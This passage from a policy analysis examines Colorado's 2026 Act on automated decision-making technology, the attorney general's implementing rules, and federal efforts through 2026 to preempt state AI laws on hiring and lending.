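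The replacement law drops the 2024 Act's exemption for small deployers, such as a firm of 40 people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an IAPP column that called the 2024 Act "never implemented", noted that Colorado's new duties apply to organizations of any size. But the old exemption covered only duties that no firm has now, and the 2024 Act already required small firms to provide notices, reasons and appeals. A small firm now has some additional record-keeping but no duty of reasonable care, so it is probably no worse off.

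### Measured against the statement and the letter

| Complaint or promise | What the 2026 Act does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement: the law regulates results regardless of intent | Drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination; leaves other discrimination law in place | Met |
| Statement: the compliance regime is complex | Ends risk programs, assessments and annual reviews; keeps notices, explanations, human review and records | Partly met |
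| Statement: exceptions for small deployers are narrow | Removes the exception | Not met |
| Statement: state rules form a patchwork | Keeps a separate Colorado regime | Not met |
| Letter: limit the definition to the most high-risk systems | Adds exclusions and a stricter test of influence, but covers technology that is not AI | Partly met |
| Letter: focus on developers and spare smaller users | Makes deployers of every size responsible for notices, explanations and reviews | Not met |
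| Letter: replace proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement | Ends website summaries and reports to the attorney general; keeps notice before use | Partly met |
| Letter: direct appeals to the attorney general | Keeps human review by the deployer | Not met |
| Letter: find other ways to welcome innovation | Adds a cure period, among other things | Too vague to judge |

Of Polis's objections, the 2026 Act most fully addresses the one about intent, which he, Weiser and Rodriguez had left out of their letter. The duties it imposes no longer depend on whether a system produces discriminatory results. Older discrimination law can still apply to unintended effects, but Polis was objecting to what the 2024 bill added.

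The promise to focus on developers was the least fulfilled. The letter wanted developers to carry the burden, but the new law puts more of it on deployers, who must deal with every applicant, borrower or tenant, while developers write documentation for their customers. Deployers do have much less to do than under the 2024 Act, so the promise could be called partly met if only the total burden mattered.

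The replacement law also keeps human review, but on different terms. Under the 2024 Act, a company could refuse a review if it was not technically feasible, or if an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest, for example because a delay might put the person's life or safety at risk. A company can now argue that a review is not commercially reasonable, which probably makes it easier to refuse. But the new law is much more specific about what a proper review involves.

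The letter had also promised to keep Colorado in line with other states that have large technology sectors. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but according to Zweifel-Keegan they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A tool that only ranks applicants for a recruiter could fall under Colorado's rules but not California's.

### Did people lose protection?

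The 2026 Act leaves out the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, risk programs and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Coleman defended the new Act as protecting consumers and being "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

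The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, was less satisfied. It welcomed the attorney general's proposed rules as a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified in October that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

The usual reply is that discrimination remains illegal. The 2026 Act preserves existing rights and remedies, and neither using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) nor complying with the Act is a defense to a discrimination claim. EPIC, CFA, and Fairplay (2026) themselves noted in their July comments on the coming rules that existing Colorado laws still bind developers and deployers.

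That reply is correct about what the law forbids, but it does not address how anyone would discover a violation. A rejected applicant sees only the decision in her own case. The new explanation may show her that a score counted against her, but not how often the tool rejects women. The 2024 Act required companies to look for such patterns, while existing law mostly relies on complaints. How much protection the repeal removed is uncertain, because no company ever had to do those reviews under threat of enforcement.

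### The attorney general's rules

The legislature required Weiser to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations after adverse decisions, correction and human review, and allowed him to clarify "materially influence". His office took informal comments until 13 July and filed a draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft also covered a separate new law on chatbots. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), an update from the law firm Seyfarth, warned that the rules would create more operational work than the statutes suggested.

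A revised draft followed on 6 October. It would have the state presume that an output had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. The Chamber also opposed making deployers name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, when the Act itself mentions "types, categories, and sources".

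Weiser held the public hearing on 26 October and adopted the rules on 19 November, though Staney reported that they were not yet final on 3 December. The adopted rules kept the presumption, which applies when a tool produces an output such as a score or rank and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut it with evidence that the person deciding independently examined substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. One of the rules' examples is a hiring manager who interviews every candidate, studies their work samples and also sees their scores. That manager can probably rebut the presumption, but one who just hires the top-ranked candidate cannot.

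The Denver firm would probably fail this test, because its recruiter never considers the low scorers. To escape the law's duties while still looking at the scores, it would need someone to assess every application properly and keep evidence of it, which would take up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Otherwise it has to meet the rules' deadlines: 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to complete that review, in which AI "may not assist".

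Business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the tight schedule at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of their obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this would not bind future enforcement decisions and gave businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

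The start date remained 1 January 2027, six weeks after Weiser adopted the rules. For now, the stay in xAI's case protects companies more firmly than Weiser's assurance does, but it could end two weeks after a ruling, and nobody outside the court knows when the court will rule.

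## 2024 to 2026: the federal preemption that Polis called for

Unless Congress acts in the last weeks of 2026, no federal law will displace Colorado's new duties before they begin on 1 January 2027. Polis had wanted such a law since 2024. There have been many attempts at federal preemption, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that, as of late November 2026, none of the main ones from the past year was a statute.

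People use the word "preemption" for three things. A federal standard replaces state rules with national ones, so a rejected job applicant still has some protection, but under federal law. A moratorium stops states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, without setting national rules in their place. Executive pressure leaves state laws in force but uses lawsuits, threats to funding and agency warnings to discourage states from keeping them.

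In his signing statement, Polis asked for a federal standard that would displace state rules and take over the job of protecting consumers. But several of the federal proposals concerned how companies develop AI, so they would not have affected Colorado's law on its use in decisions about jobs, loans and the like.

| Date | Federal measure | Kind | Would it reach a state law on hiring and lending? |
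| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban in the House budget bill | Moratorium | Yes |
| November 2025 | Attempt to use the annual defense bill | Ban on enforcing state laws | Probably |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Executive pressure | A target, but the order cannot displace it |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Proposal for a federal standard | Probably |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Federal standard, with three years of preemption | Mostly not |
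| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement | Executive pressure | A target, on an untested theory |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Federal standard | No |
| November 2026 | Revision of the FRONTIER Act | Federal minimum standard | Apparently not |

### The moratorium of 2025

In mid-May 2025, about a week after Rodriguez's rewrite failed in the Colorado legislature, Republicans on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They put the ban in the budget bill that became that summer's tax law. The ban covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, so it would have blocked enforcement of the 2024 Act. States could still have enforced laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as the general ban on job discrimination.

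Polis supported the idea, though not necessarily its ten-year length. His office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he backed preempting state law "for several years" to give Congress time to work out a national solution. The office presented this as his longstanding position. He had always preferred a national policy, but he was now also willing to suspend the states' rules first and trust Congress to write the replacement later.

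A pause would also have helped Polis in Colorado by stopping the 2024 Act from taking effect in February 2026, which the state legislature had just failed to do.

The main argument for the moratorium was the cost of complying with state laws. The Reason Foundation cited an estimate, published by the American Enterprise Institute, that a similar California law on algorithmic decisions would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year, and it asked readers to imagine that cost multiplied across the states. Simple multiplication overstates the total, because a firm that has assessed its résumé software for one state can reuse much of the work in the next. But the firm still has to read each new law and find the differences, and small firms feel that expense most.

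In the Senate, Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly because the budget procedure they were using excludes provisions that don't affect spending or revenue. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after the compromise failed.

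In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. House leaders hoped to attach it to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Members of both parties objected, and the final bill left it out.

### Weiser's conditions

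Weiser, who had joined Polis in asking for a national framework in June 2024, opposed the moratorium. In late 2025 he wrote to the leaders of both chambers (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*) that a broad ban without a federal framework behind it would promise "great mischief", and he feared it would in effect give immunity to companies whose AI caused harm. His examples were mostly chatbots that had encouraged suicide or engaged children in sexual conversations, not hiring software.

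He would accept preemption if Congress enacted clear and enforceable protections suited to the different risks of AI in different sectors, and if state attorneys general could enforce them. He had taken the same position on data privacy in 2019. On those terms, he thought federal law should displace state authority "in most areas", and he even cited Colorado's costs for employers that use AI in hiring as an example of the trouble with a patchwork of state laws.

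Polis and Weiser wanted much the same outcome, but Polis would have suspended state laws while Congress worked on a national one, whereas Weiser would have kept them until Congress finished. Congress's record favors Weiser's caution. Had the states stopped enforcing their laws in the summer of 2025, consumers would have gone at least a year and a half with neither the state rules nor a federal replacement. Polis could reply that a moratorium might itself have pushed Congress to act, since nobody could then have left the job to the states. But companies that disliked regulation would have had a strong reason to let the pause continue.

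### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Days after the defense bill emerged without a preemption provision, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), he singled out Colorado's 2024 Act in the order as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results". The argument is that a company afraid of liability for unequal outcomes might adjust its system's answers until the outcomes looked equal.

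That could happen, but the 2024 Act required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination and did not require any particular output. "False" is also an odd word for much of what the Act covered, such as a résumé score, which is a guess about who will do a job well. If the software penalizes applicants for employment gaps that don't predict performance, removing the penalty makes the score more accurate.

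The order directed the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws. States whose AI laws were deemed "onerous" would lose access to any money from a federal broadband program that was left over after they had paid for building networks. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how existing federal law might override state AI laws, and two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

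None of this repealed any part of Colorado's law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and so can regulations that an agency issues with authority from Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to his own officials. He can tell them to sue Colorado, but a judge would decide the case. Four days after the president signed the order, Alan Butler, the executive director of EPIC, likewise wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

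The pressure can still work without a legal victory. No judge had ruled on the merits of xAI's lawsuit, which the Justice Department had joined, when Colorado agreed to hold off enforcement. The threat of losing funding may also influence legislators, whether or not it is lawful. After seeing a draft of the order, Weiser called withholding funds unconstitutional coercion. He promised to go to court if the administration went ahead, but repeated that Colorado's law had "much room for improvement".

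It is unclear whether Polis endorsed the order. He shared its aim of avoiding a patchwork of state laws, and he also wanted the 2024 Act changed. But in both his 2024 and 2025 statements he called for Congress to act, and the order threatened Colorado with a loss of funding, so his support for a moratorium does not imply that he supported the order.

### The FTC and the repealed law

On 1 July 2026, seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the federal government again singled out Colorado's AI law when the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced a proposed policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs. The proposal carried out the instruction in Trump's order, and the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on it until 31 July. The agency wrote in its announcement that Colorado's Act "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs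 to serve the state's ideological goals.

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described Colorado's regulations as already repealed. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) called the Act "recently revised". Legislators had passed the repeal, but it had not yet taken effect.

Federal law forbids companies from deceiving consumers. The FTC argues that a company may be doing so if it secretly steers its AI away from what users reasonably expect, even if it does this to obey a state law. On this theory, a state law that requires such steering conflicts with federal law and is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

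Suppose the vendor of the Denver firm's software stops it from marking down applicants for employment gaps, because doing so leads it to reject more women, and tells nobody. On the FTC's theory, the vendor might be deceiving a customer who expects scores based only on the hiring criteria the customer chose. But the proposed statement also acknowledges that truthful disclosure may prevent the deception. If the vendor can satisfy both governments by telling its customers about the change, it is hard to see a conflict. However, the FTC attached conditions to this option, and a court might still find that the state law obstructs a federal purpose.

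The theory fits the 2026 Act even less well, because that law doesn't require vendors to skew scores. The FTC was attacking the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had just dropped.

A policy statement also has limited legal force, because it announces how an agency reads the law it enforces, and courts can disagree. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law. The law firm Steptoe more cautiously observed that the proposal left open how far implied preemption reaches and how courts would weigh competing federal and state requirements. The policy statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

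### What Congress considered in 2026

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was closer than the executive order to Polis's 2024 request because it proposed a statute. It would probably have preempted state laws on hiring and lending, given the broad wording of the proposed standard and the order's attack on Colorado. It is more doubtful that the standard would have protected job applicants. Polis had asked for consumer protection as well as uniform rules, and EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

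In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the largest AI developers publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits. State attorneys general would have shared in enforcement, which was one of Weiser's conditions. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

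The override would have expired after three years, to force Congress to revisit the subject. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that states could still regulate what happens after a model is deployed, including how people use it, and that civil rights and labor laws would remain in force. So the Denver firm would still have owed its applicants every notice, explanation and review that Colorado requires.

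The draft's effect on its software vendor is less certain. Colorado requires developers to describe the categories of their training data to customers, and the draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of theirs. Colorado's requirement would probably have survived because it concerns the sale of a product for particular decisions, but a vendor could have argued otherwise. Trahan's office did not list Colorado's law among those the draft would override.

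On a few subjects, the draft came close to a moratorium. For example, it would have partly displaced California's requirement to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video, and offered voluntary federal standards instead.

Preemption drew the heaviest criticism, and it came from people who disagreed on other issues. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

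According to Trahan's press release on Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety as the targets. The bill expressly preserves state rules for deployers and users, along with generally applicable laws.

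The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control. A biased résumé tool falls far short of that definition. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office promoted the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Polis might have described it the same way, but the regulations in question were different from the ones that concerned him. If Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, a company hiring in Colorado and California would still have faced the same two sets of hiring rules.

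On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that called for "floor preemption", in which federal law overrides weaker state laws but lets stronger ones stand. If federal law required an audit every year and a state required one every six months, the state's rule would survive. A floor for hiring and lending would give developers a common minimum but could leave much of the patchwork Polis complained about in place. Someone would also have to decide which state laws counted as "more protective". The revision appears to keep the bill's focus on frontier developers, so Colorado's law would again fall outside its scope.

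### The position in December 2026

Congress had shown little sign of hurrying before the November elections. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published in late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The new defense bill was the obvious vehicle for a late attempt at preemption, as it had been a year earlier. In late November, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) described an AI-related dispute over the bill in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, but it concerned export controls, not state AI laws. No preemption statute had passed by the end of November.

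Democrats won both chambers in the elections and take control on 3 January 2027, two days after Colorado's new duties begin. They want to move fast on AI, and *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) described Senate Democrats debating how best to limit it. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). He set out the plan in a letter to Colorado's Senator John Hickenlooper.

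This Congress is probably more likely than the last to pass a federal standard, and less likely to pass a moratorium alone. But the proposals furthest along concern the safety of the most powerful models, and their sponsors have been moving toward leaving stronger state laws in place. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and his administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. Replacing Colorado's law with a national one on AI in hiring and lending is not central to either side's plans.
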